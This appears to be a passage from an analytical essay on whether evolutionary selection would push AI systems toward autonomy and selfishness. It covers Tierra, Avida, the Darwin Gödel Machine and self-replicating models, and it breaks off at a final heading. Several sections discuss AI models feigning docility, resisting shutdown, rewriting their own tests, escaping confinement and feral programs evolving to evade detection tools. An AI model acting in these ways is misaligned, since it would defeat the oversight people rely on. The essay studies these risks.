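Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions and deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in a 2009 book that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He placed evolving populations in an abstract "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include:

- how faithfully individuals reproduce;
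- how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck;
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in an individual make only small differences to its success;
- how far reproduction is the job of specialised parts, such as eggs and sperm.

Most animal populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, with plenty of variation and faithful but imperfect copying. Many other populations are marginal cases. Cells multiply in a growing body, but the ones that multiply most generally don't do so because they are fitter. Empires expand or shrink according to their strength but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses reproduce without mutating.

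Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it will act on AI, but bases his expectation of selfishness on animals that evolved by blind selection. Dogs meet the same minimal conditions, and breeders have made many of them meek. Hendrycks had anticipated a similar objection in an appendix, where he rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection, partly because competition often dictates what people select. He also quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial to which traits evolve.

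They are right about that, since a definition that covers both wolves and spaniels can't predict which of them AI systems will resemble. Hendrycks's point about competition is still open, because it depends on how much freedom buyers and developers have. A marginal case can also be dangerous. We therefore need to ask whether each difference between machines and organisms weakens the evolutionary argument, speeds up the process, or does both.

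### Variation and inheritance

Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs. When bacteria are exposed to an antibiotic, a few cells may already happen to carry a mutation that protects them, and their descendants take over. Engineers, by contrast, usually make a change because they expect it to help. Training also directs changes toward better performance. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that natural selection and most learning algorithms share a mathematical form, in which a value changes in proportion to how steeply performance improves as the value rises. Natural selection depends on differences within a population, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, can calculate the slope for a single model. A model can therefore improve without rivals or offspring. Directed variation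 makes progress much faster, but it weakens the comparison with animals, because the trainer's measure of performance may have nothing to do with spreading copies.

Some biologists are worried in large part about how fast AI could evolve. In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of "evolvable AI". Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems could improve by design instead of waiting for useful random mutations, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute in Hungary.

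AI models can be copied more accurately than DNA, which has mixed effects on selection. The enzymes that copy DNA get about one letter in 100,000 wrong, which would put 30,000 errors into each copy of the human genome's three billion letters. Proofreading and repair reduce the rate in animals and plants to at most about one in ten billion. A computer can copy a model's file and confirm that every digit is the same. Hendrycks counts this as an advantage for AI, and it does let a successful design spread without deteriorating. But selection requires differences between copies, so perfect copying weakens the case for blind selection unless variation comes from somewhere else. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where most of it would come from.

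Bacteria can take up a gene for antibiotic resistance from a very different lineage, a process called horizontal inheritance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's suggestion that a language model could do something similar by predicting which function it needs to survive and replicate, then finding and incorporating code for it. Companies already borrow methods from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as such borrowing mixes lines of descent. That seems too strong, since bacteria exchange genes constantly and selection still spreads resistance very effectively. Borrowing mostly speeds up evolution. It also makes ancestry a poorer guide to what a system will be like, because a careful company's next model may contain a technique from a careless one.

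Organisms seldom inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at the forge. Many bacteria are an exception, because they store pieces of DNA from viruses that attacked them and pass the resulting immunity to their descendants. In AI this kind of inheritance is routine. If a company trains a model further and saves the result, every later copy has what the model learned. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) also compares the initial training of language models to this "Lamarckian" inheritance, because the ways people commonly use language become part of the model's structure.

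Inheriting acquired traits greatly speeds up change, because a lesson one system learns can reach millions of copies in a single update. Behaviour that looks evolved may also have been acquired through training. Estep thinks that when today's models appear to protect themselves, they are imitating the human self-preservation described in their training data. If so, this behaviour is not evidence that selection has given them a survival instinct, though an imitated habit of resisting shutdown could still do harm.

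Evolution also mostly proceeds by small steps, each of which has to leave a working organism. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck into the chest and back up, because it follows a route inherited from fishlike ancestors and no small change would have straightened it. Engineers can discard a design and start again. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following explicit rules and searching 200 million moves a second. AlphaZero, whose design shared almost nothing with Deep Blue's, later learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

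Large steps let designers reach solutions that gradual evolution would probably never find. They also weaken the retention of traits, which Hendrycks's argument relies on. He replies that rapid change can consist of many small steps, in which each version inherits most of the one before. This is a fair description of software updates, but it fits a completely new design less well.

### Foresight

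Natural selection can't prepare a population for a danger it has not yet met. Many island birds lost the ability to fly while there were no ground predators, and had little defence when ships brought rats and cats. An AI company can test a model for a danger that has never occurred, and retrain or abandon it if it fails. Foresight therefore weakens the evolutionary argument, although it also speeds up improvement by letting engineers discard many bad ideas before building them.

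How much it weakens the argument depends on how well developers can see what they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich concede that deep-learning systems are largely opaque, but note that people bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They also admit that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, yet a service handling a million tasks a day would have about ten such failures daily.

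Boudry and Friederich add that selection need not become blind even if AI systems take over their own development, because intelligent systems would plan their successors. Over the past few centuries, human planning has partly replaced blind selection in farming and culture, and they tentatively extrapolate that greater intelligence will further reduce the role of blind selection. Even if they are right, this is limited reassurance, because an AI system with foresight could deliberately make its successors more autonomous, perhaps faster than blind selection would.

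### Individuals, generations and death

It can be hard to say what counts as an individual organism. A famous aspen grove in Utah has more than 40,000 trunks but a single root system, so it can be counted as one tree or as a forest. Language models raise a similar problem. If a company runs 100,000 copies of one model, the copies form a large population with no equivalent of genetic variation. If only distinct models count, the population of frontier models is small but varied, and chance has more influence in small populations. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers already apply cycles of variation and selection to whole models, users' prompts and system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave.

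The length of a generation depends on this choice. Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would last 42 minutes each, and a billion would last 2.5 seconds each. A program can rewrite and test a short prompt in minutes, so a million generations is plausible for prompts. Training a frontier model takes months. A company that produced four new models a year would produce 320 generations in 80 years, about as many as humans have had in the last 8,000 years. Evolution could therefore be very fast for prompts, which change only part of a model's behaviour, but the argument from rapid generations is much weaker for the models themselves.

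Estep's list of human attributes that AI systems lack includes inherent mortality, a reproductive drive, and the division between a body that dies and genes that carry on. An adult mayfly has at most a few days to breed, and it will leave no descendants if it doesn't try. A model's file doesn't age, so its owner can store it for ten years and then run it again unchanged. A model can therefore persist without reproducing, which weakens the case for expecting it to have animal-like drives.

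Selection can still happen without natural death if some variants spread faster than others and computing power is limited. Estep sees some merit in Hendrycks's argument, but says it must account for the fact that several usual ingredients of natural selection are weak or missing, including large populations of variants and a regular source of truly new variation. But a system that never grows old benefits even more from anything that keeps people from switching it off. People can also reverse a change by restoring a stored older version when a new one turns out badly.

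### Who controls copying

Companies decide which AI models to train, release and withdraw, much as breeders decide which pedigree dogs mate. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. They consider guided selection even more important than guided variation, because a breeder working with random mutations can still choose which animals to keep.

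People's control over copying weakens Hendrycks's argument more than any other difference does, because they can refuse to copy a system that has the traits he expects to spread. If they lost that control, and systems that copied themselves also varied, blind selection could begin. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. Horizontal inheritance, the inheritance of acquired traits and large steps would then make the danger worse by speeding up a process that nobody was directing.

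### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that helps show where these differences have their effect. It divides the change in a population's average into a part due to unequal copying and a part due to differences between the originals and their copies:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's score on some trait, and z̄ is the average score. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies an individual leaves divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if high scorers tend to leave more copies. Δz is the difference between an individual's score and its copies' score, and E is the average over the original population. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term.

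The equation comes from subtracting the old average of z from the new one. If a type makes up a share q of the population, its share after copying is q′ = wq. The new average is the sum of q′(z + Δz) over all types, and the old one is the sum of qz. The difference is the sum of (q′ − q)z plus the sum of q′Δz. The first sum equals the covariance of w and z, because w averages 1, and the second equals the average of wΔz. As Frank stresses, the derivation assumes nothing about what the values are or how they change.

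Suppose three systems score 2, 4 and 6 for operational autonomy, and the more autonomous ones leave more copies.

| Score (z) | Copies | Relative fitness (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 9 |

The original average score is 4. The average of the last column is 14/3, or 4.67, and subtracting 4 gives a covariance of 0.67. If every copy has the same score as its original, the transmission term is zero and selection raises the average from 4 to 4.67. If the designers instead reduce every copy's score by one point, perhaps by requiring human approval for more actions, the transmission term is −1. The total change is then −0.33, and the average falls to 3.67.

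The average falls even though the most autonomous system left the most copies and the copies rank in the same order as their originals. In his main text, Hendrycks requires only that later systems tend to resemble earlier ones, and these copies do. In his appendix, he follows Godfrey-Smith in setting a stricter requirement, that traits pass on without a developmental bias. Cutting a point from every copy is such a bias. Hendrycks also cites the Price equation to show that Darwinian principles apply outside biology. That is correct, but the equation holds whether autonomy rises or falls, so it can't support a prediction in either direction.

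The main difference between machines and organisms is therefore that people can deliberately set both terms for machines. In wild populations, mutations are mostly small and undirected, so the transmission term usually contributes little to adaptation. In machines, the transmission term includes engineers' changes, further training and complete redesigns, and it can be large, whether positive or negative. People can also make the selection term negative by copying the least autonomous system most. If systems that score 2, 4 and 6 for autonomy leave 3, 2 and 1 copies, the average score falls from 4 to 3.33 without any redesign.

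Boudry and Friederich's view that guided selection has the greatest influence may be wrong for frontier models. A new model often differs more from its predecessor than the predecessor did from its competitors, which suggests that the transmission term is larger than the selection term, although nobody seems to have measured either. But designers may not be free to make any change they like if customers leave a company that keeps reducing its models' autonomy.

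These differences mean that machines won't necessarily come to resemble evolved animals, but they give no reason to expect autonomy to stay low. If the designers in the example add a point to every copy instead of removing one, the average rises to 5.67. That increase is more than twice what selection and copying alone would have caused. Machines may also become more autonomous without animal drives. Estep argues that the people who control AI systems already protect them, improve them and acquire resources for them, which theorists expected AI systems to do for themselves. A system could work unattended for months because its owners wanted it to, even if it had no interest in its own survival.

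## What happens when programs are left to evolve?

The Price equation can't predict whether autonomy will rise or fall, but experiments can show which way selection moves it under known conditions. They also help with a problem Popper raised, that life on Earth has only one history. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, complained that biology has a "sample size of one" and proposed to enlarge it by letting self-copying programs evolve in a computer. A test-tube experiment in the 1960s had already given some indication of what he would find.

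### Spiegelman's shrinking molecule

Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at the University of Illinois, worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. In nature, this RNA has to get into a bacterium and direct it to make a protein coat and part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. Spiegelman put the RNA into a tube that already contained the enzyme, along with salts and the building blocks of RNA. After the enzyme had made many copies, he moved some of them to a fresh tube and repeated the process.

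The enzyme finishes a short strand sooner than a long one, so a strand that had lost a section by accident left more copies. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost most of its original 4,500 or so bases, the chemical letters of its genes. The best-known shortened strand from this line of research has 218 bases, less than 5 per cent of the original length. The enzyme copies this strand very quickly, but the strand can't infect a bacterium because it has lost the genes for doing so.

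All of Lewontin's conditions held in the tube, and the molecule that evolved could do much less on its own than its ancestor. The tube was an artificially easy environment, which explains the loss. Spiegelman supplied the copying enzyme, so the genes for making it only slowed copying down.

### Tierra

Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, called his system Tierra, Spanish for "Earth". It was a virtual computer, simulated by software on a real one. Ray chose this partly for safety, since self-copying programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that nobody could eradicate. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, so he also designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which programs were more likely to survive mutation.

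Tierra's programs, which Ray called creatures, occupy a block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. The operating system gives each creature a slice of processor time in turn and stops creatures from overwriting one another, although they can read and run one another's code. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the "reaper" begins deleting creatures, starting mostly with the oldest and the most error-prone. Copying introduces about one random change for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions.

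Ray wrote the first creature by hand, using 80 instructions, and it could only copy itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. Then it requests a block of memory that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. About 375 creatures filled the soup.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps, and Ray traced how a single mutation could produce one. The mutation changes the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the creature's end. The mutant therefore miscalculates its length and copies only its first 45 instructions, which leaves its offspring without a copying routine. This offspring can't reproduce alone, but if a complete creature is close enough in the soup, the parasite finds and runs that creature's copying routine. This doesn't harm the host directly, but the host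 now has to compete for space with a parasite little more than half its length.

Some creatures with 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, until a parasite with 51 instructions overcame their resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of what to copy, so the parasite's processor time goes into making more hyper-parasites. These drove the parasites to extinction and left the soup full of close relatives. "Social" creatures with 61 instructions appeared next, which could copy themselves only beside a similar neighbour. They were followed by cheaters with 27 instructions, which took control as it passed between the social creatures. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest creature had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast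 as the ancestor.

Ray programmed none of these relationships. The 45-instruction parasites and the social creatures had both lost the ancestor's ability to reproduce alone. Like biological viruses, they still had reproductive autonomy, but they needed more from their neighbours to use it than the ancestor did. The blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) quotes the claim by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". Tierra supports this claim for at least cheating and parasitism. It also shows that a program can become more troublesome to others while becoming less self-sufficient.

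Ray controlled how processor time in Tierra depended on a program's length, so Tierra doesn't show that evolution always makes programs smaller. If every program gets the same slice of time, short ones finish copying sooner. Ray studied parasite ecology under settings that favoured small programs. When he made the slices proportional to length, programs stayed near 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then, within another million or two steps, the population shifted to programs of about 400 to 800 instructions. When he favoured large programs, they usually grew into the upper hundreds of instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000.

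Growth was also dangerous, because Ray hadn't lowered the mutation rate to match. An 80-instruction creature makes a copying error in at most about 8 per cent of its copies, whereas a 1,000-instruction creature averages between 0.4 and 1 error per copy. Two communities died out soon after their dominant creatures reached 700 to 1,400 instructions, probably because hardly any of them could still copy themselves accurately.

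### Avida's rewards

Tierra inspired Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown began at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Like Tierra's programs, Avida's copy themselves and mutate, but an experimenter can also reward them for doing something else. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study how evolution produces complex abilities.

Programs that performed any of nine logical operations on numbers received extra processor time, which let them reproduce faster. The two easiest operations doubled a program's speed. The hardest, "equals", which compares two numbers digit by digit, multiplied it by 32. The programs had only one logical instruction, called NAND, and "equals" takes at least five correctly combined NANDs. The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any of the nine operations. Longer programs also received proportionally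 more processor time, which removed most of the advantage of shrinking.

"Equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The programs that first performed it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they relied on many earlier mutations that had spread because they helped with simpler operations. Some of those earlier mutations had been harmful when they first appeared. No particular simpler operation was essential, since different populations took different routes. But when the researchers rewarded only "equals", it did not evolve in any of 50 populations.

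So people chose the goal and the intermediate steps, but left evolution to find a way to reach them. Every environment has rewards, and a bacterium that evolves a way to digest a new sugar also gains energy from something it didn't choose. That is a good reason to treat Avida as real evolution. But the result isn't evidence for rising autonomy, because the programs became more complex without getting any better at maintaining themselves, and comparing two numbers was useful to them only while the experimenters rewarded it.

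### Does novelty run out?

Ray hoped for open-ended evolution, which *TerraLingua* (2026) describes as a process that keeps producing new and increasingly complex results without settling into equilibrium. Tierra seemed promising at first, but later researchers found that it and similar systems eventually stop producing anything new, and either repeat earlier results or barely change. In 1997 Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues compared a Tierra-like model called Evita with the history of life, and concluded that such systems lack the signs of continuing innovation found in nature.

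Evita was a rather unfair substitute for Tierra, because its programs interacted very little and it had no parasites. Ray thought that adaptation to other creatures drives most diversification, and one of his experiments supports him. He started with 20 size classes of host, and after 30 million steps only the eight smallest were left. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 classes survived, including the parasite. But Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's own creatures and found that it didn't grow either.

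Anyone who expects evolution to keep raising autonomy indefinitely has to explain why these systems stall. The simplest explanation is that their worlds are tiny. A soup of 60,000 instructions, with the same few resources everywhere, offers far fewer ways to survive and reproduce than an ocean does. If that is right, the stalls are due more to the limits of these worlds than to the limits of evolution, but they still show that copying, variation and selection are not enough by themselves to keep complexity growing.

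Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. *TerraLingua* points out that most definitions require researchers to choose what to measure beforehand, although an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty nobody thought to measure. Under a definition Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, a system is open-ended if an observer finds its products both new and learnable, so the answer can vary with the observer.

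Recent work mostly relies on language models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces one approach back to Evolution through Large Models, in which a model trained on code proposes the mutations. These mutations are much more likely to work than random changes. *TerraLingua* puts language-model agents in a shared world without preset objectives. *OpenLife* (2026) gives agents a changeable memory and limited resources, and reports that they rewrote their own identities and adapted to a hostile environment, though it presents the system only as a proof of concept. Because all these models have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, it is hard to tell how much of the novelty comes from the artificial world and how much from the models' training.

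### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will be beneficial. In practice, almost no useful change can be proved beneficial beforehand. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system rewrites a coding agent, measures how well the new version performs, and keeps it as a possible parent of later versions.

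The system starts with one simple agent and an archive to store its descendants. At each step it picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and agents with few working children, so a mediocre agent that has rarely been picked can be chosen ahead of a better one. The parent examines the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent. The language model that powers the agents stays the same, and only the software around it changes.

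Zhang and colleagues ran 80 such steps, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects. The share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other improvements, the agents learned to view files by line and to make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had never used. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

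The archive mattered because progress wasn't steady. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, much as some harmful mutations in Avida later proved useful. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, one bad change held back every agent after it. When they stopped improving the agent that did the rewriting, the gains soon tapered off.

Operational autonomy rose in this experiment, at least in the sense that agents finished more work without help. It rose because people had chosen tests that measure this. Boudry points out that human designers set the benchmarks that largely decide which agents reproduce. People also fixed the rules for choosing parents, and the system couldn't change them. Boudry repeats a comparison that Claude suggested to him, which likens the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed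 to an antibiotic. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry still think such methods are moving closer to feral evolution, but Boudry disagrees.

Its successors make more of the process editable. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that the original worked because getting better at coding also made an agent better at rewriting itself. Getting better at poetry would not have that effect. They therefore combined the part that does the task with the part that makes improvements, and let the system rewrite both. The system improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and it developed general tools such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. These tools still helped when the researchers moved the system to grading mathematical solutions.

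The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by whole branches of descendants and is named after Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents, although a preliminary experiment let the system modify that rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. A system that could also rewrite its own tests might raise its score by making them easier.

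### Language models that copy themselves

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine don't copy the language model they run on, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) studies small models that do reproduce. Each has a "genome", a short text that also works as a program. A controlled environment called "the box" runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to output the same text. The box then prompts the new model and uses its output as the next genome, so errors in the output are mutations.

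Hintze changed the criterion for which models left descendants, and the results differed sharply. The first two experiments in the table used populations of 100 with the same ancestor, and the other two followed single lines of descent from other ancestors.

| What selection favoured | What happened |
|---|---|
| fast replication only | a mutant that barely trained its model took over, and its offspring couldn't reproduce |
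| working offspring within a fixed computing budget | the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations |
| accurate and cheap copying | the cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the model lost its attention layer |
| skill at catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones | performance became perfect after 107 steps, while the cost of a copy doubled early on |

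The third result closely resembles Spiegelman's. Attention lets a language model relate one part of a text to another, but a model that only has to recite one fixed text can manage without it. That line also carried a short story that the program never used, which mutations gradually garbled and cut from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. In another line, 26 of 100 stored facts mutated over 300 steps because nothing selected for keeping them. The first result shows why fitness should not be equated with speed, since the fastest replicator left no grandchildren.

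These models are tiny, and the box supplies their computing power, runs their programs and prompts them to reproduce. Hintze argues, as Butler did with his clover, that this dependence doesn't disqualify them as replicators. But copying a large model's file exactly produces no variation for selection to act on, and Hintze judges that teaching a full-sized successor from scratch is technically and economically infeasible for now. Writing a small self-replicator is much easier, and five of the nine leading models that Hintze asked to write one succeeded.

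### When independence pays

Across these experiments, selection favoured whatever left more working copies in its environment, whether a shorter molecule, a parasite, a logical operation or a better coding agent. Selection favours independence only when losing it means leaving fewer copies, as sometimes happened in Tierra. Parasites did well there while hosts were common. As hosts became scarce, most parasites could no longer find a copying routine nearby, and their failed searches moved them up the reaper's list. Once those parasites had died off, the self-copying hosts recovered and the cycle began again.

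Self-sufficiency therefore survived in Tierra because help ran short, which never happened with Spiegelman's RNA. Today's AI models are closer to the RNA, because people supply the electricity, the repairs and the copying. A variant that could provide these for itself would use extra resources without leaving more copies. That ability could become an advantage if the supply became unreliable or if people started withholding it from particular variants.

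## If people choose which systems are copied, does autonomy still rise?

People already choose not to copy some AI systems, for example when a company decides not to release a model. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which people set the criteria and control which variants reproduce. They doubt that such selection will produce selfish or dominant machines. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that the comparison is falsely reassuring. The two sides have debated it since.

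### Breeding for obedience

Dog owners have often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich use this selection against selfishness to explain why many breeds are meek and obedient.

They expect something similar with AI. Developers try to weed out models that show signs of deceit, customers want products that follow instructions, and regulators can add requirements. A general-purpose model also has to pass tests for many uses, which gives people more chances to correct it.

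One objection is that a selfish system might work out what its developers were looking for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would undermine its own domestication, but they point out that the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection producing the selfishness. But as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, a model could still become deceptive in some other way.

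A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Domestication is defined by control of reproduction, so a fully domesticated system has no reproductive autonomy, but its owners may want it to have a great deal of operational autonomy. Shepherds, for example, bred guardian dogs to stay with a flock and protect it when nobody was there. Machines could therefore remain domesticated indefinitely while needing less and less supervision. Boudry and Friederich's argument counts against the strong conclusion, that machines will govern and reproduce themselves, but not against the weak one.

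Their reassurance doesn't extend to feral evolution, in which systems copy themselves and compete without human control. They expect this would produce animal-like drives, including resistance to being switched off. In his later essay, Boudry finds it plausible that somebody will eventually release such systems, by accident or on purpose. One of his readers adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit traits that earlier breeders selected. Feral AI systems would also descend from docile ones, but they would stay docile only if that didn't stop them from spreading.

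### Traits that come together

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call domestication the breeder scenario and feral evolution the ecosystem scenario. Their main objection is that AI developers, unlike farmers, select for cognitive capacity, and people control other species largely because they are cleverer. Breeding for more milk or larger maize plants doesn't make cows or crops harder to control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they warn that selecting for cognitive capacity is "closing the very gap that enables human control". But they think a system can be dangerous without being cleverer than people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

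Boudry replies that for decades programmers have been selecting chess programs for greater cognitive capacity. These programs now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a cognitive ability can grow without any loss of control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent that gets better at finding faults in software may also get better at finding them in the software that confines it, even if it has no desire for dominance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's account of farming is also incomplete, because breeders have selected for tameness as well as for milk. A cow that injures the person milking her is a poor choice for breeding even if she gives plenty of milk. Much therefore depends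 on how closely the wanted trait is linked to the unwanted one, and on how much progress breeders give up by selecting against the unwanted one.

Biologists can calculate this with the multivariate breeder's equation, which Russell Lande published in 1979:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how steeply reproductive success rises with each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variances and covariances. A trait's heritable variance is the part of its variation that offspring inherit, and a positive covariance means offspring tend to inherit high values of two traits together.

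Consider an invented population of AI systems that vary in capability and in operational autonomy, such as how long they work before asking a person for approval. Each trait has a heritable variance of 0.5, and the covariance between them is 0.2. If the gradients are b₁ for capability and b₂ for autonomy, the equation becomes:

change in capability = 0.5b₁ + 0.2b₂

change in autonomy = 0.2b₁ + 0.5b₂

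Suppose developers select for capability with a gradient of 1 and ignore autonomy. Capability rises by 0.5 per generation, and autonomy still rises by 0.2. To hold autonomy still, developers have to select against it with a gradient b₂ such that 0.2 + 0.5b₂ = 0, so b₂ = −0.4. The gain in capability then falls to 0.42 per generation.

| Gradient on capability | Gradient on autonomy | Change in capability | Change in autonomy |
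|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.42 | 0 |

In this example, holding autonomy constant slows progress in capability by 16 per cent. If the variances stay constant, developers need about 12 generations to make the progress they would otherwise make in 10. A closer link between autonomy and capability would slow progress much more. With a covariance of 0.45, holding autonomy constant would require a gradient of −0.9, and capability would rise by only 0.095 per generation. If the covariance were zero, holding autonomy constant would not slow progress at all. The same calculation applies to any other trait linked to capability, including a tendency to exceed instructions.

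Nobody seems to have measured these covariances for AI systems, so the example can't settle the dispute. It does show that both sides could be right under different conditions. Breeders can hold back an unwanted trait even when it is linked to a wanted one, as Boudry expects, but only if they can detect it and keep selecting against it. Unlike traditional breeders, AI developers can also change the trait directly by training a capable model to ask for permission, which may weaken the link between autonomy and capability.

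### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that no single breeder controls AI, and they think the situation looks more like ecology than farming. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model. Even if the developer selected for docility, online platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour versions good at attacking computers.

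Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always depended on many people choosing separately. Thousands of people, many of whom weren't consciously breeding anything, shaped medieval crops and dog breeds this way. He thinks AI systems are less likely to all become selfish if many people with different tastes select them, just as dog breeders' different tastes produced very different dogs. Some people will breed harmful systems, but he compares these to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. In both cases the harm comes from what people want, not from blind selection.

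Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating compound. Boudry thinks it adds nothing to say that the plants manipulated their growers, since the growers' wishes already explain what happened. He is right that having several breeders doesn't make selection blind.

However, different tastes cancel out only where people disagree. If nearly everyone wants more capable systems, selection for capability stays strong and also changes the traits linked to it. Suppose that in the invented population half the selection comes from people who select against autonomy with a gradient of −0.4, and half from people who ignore autonomy. The average gradient is −0.2, which is too weak to offset the effect of selection for capability. Autonomy therefore rises by 0.1 per generation, even though foresighted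 people make every decision and none of them wants more autonomy.

### Imperfect containment

Control measures can strengthen the traits they are meant to suppress. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare attempts to contain evolving AI with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. They argue that imperfect containment will select for the ability to escape.

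Suppose a million self-copying programs are spreading across the internet, and 100 of them are variants that hide from a detection tool. The tool deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary programs but only 90 per cent of the hidden ones. About 1,000 ordinary programs and 10 hidden ones survive, so the hidden share rises from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million in the same proportions, a second round raises the share to about half, and a third raises it to about 99 per cent. If the tool deleted every program, this evolution could not happen.

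This is why the three researchers want people to have complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry accepts the reasoning about containment but doubts that disaster would follow. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that defenders would have domesticated AI systems to help them hunt down the feral ones. He concedes that humans exterminated several large animals in prehistory, but says those animals were far less intelligent than humans, whereas feral AI systems would face domesticated ones.

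His computer-virus example is good evidence about programs that can do little beyond spreading, but weaker evidence about programs that could study a new defence and rewrite themselves to get around it. The comparison with parasites has a different problem. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies out too, but feral AI systems would live on computers, not in people. For now they would still need people to maintain the computers, so wiping people out would eventually destroy the systems as well. But selection has no foresight, and the systems could do great damage by taking over computing power and electricity long before the loss of human maintenance affected them.

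### The exchange in PNAS

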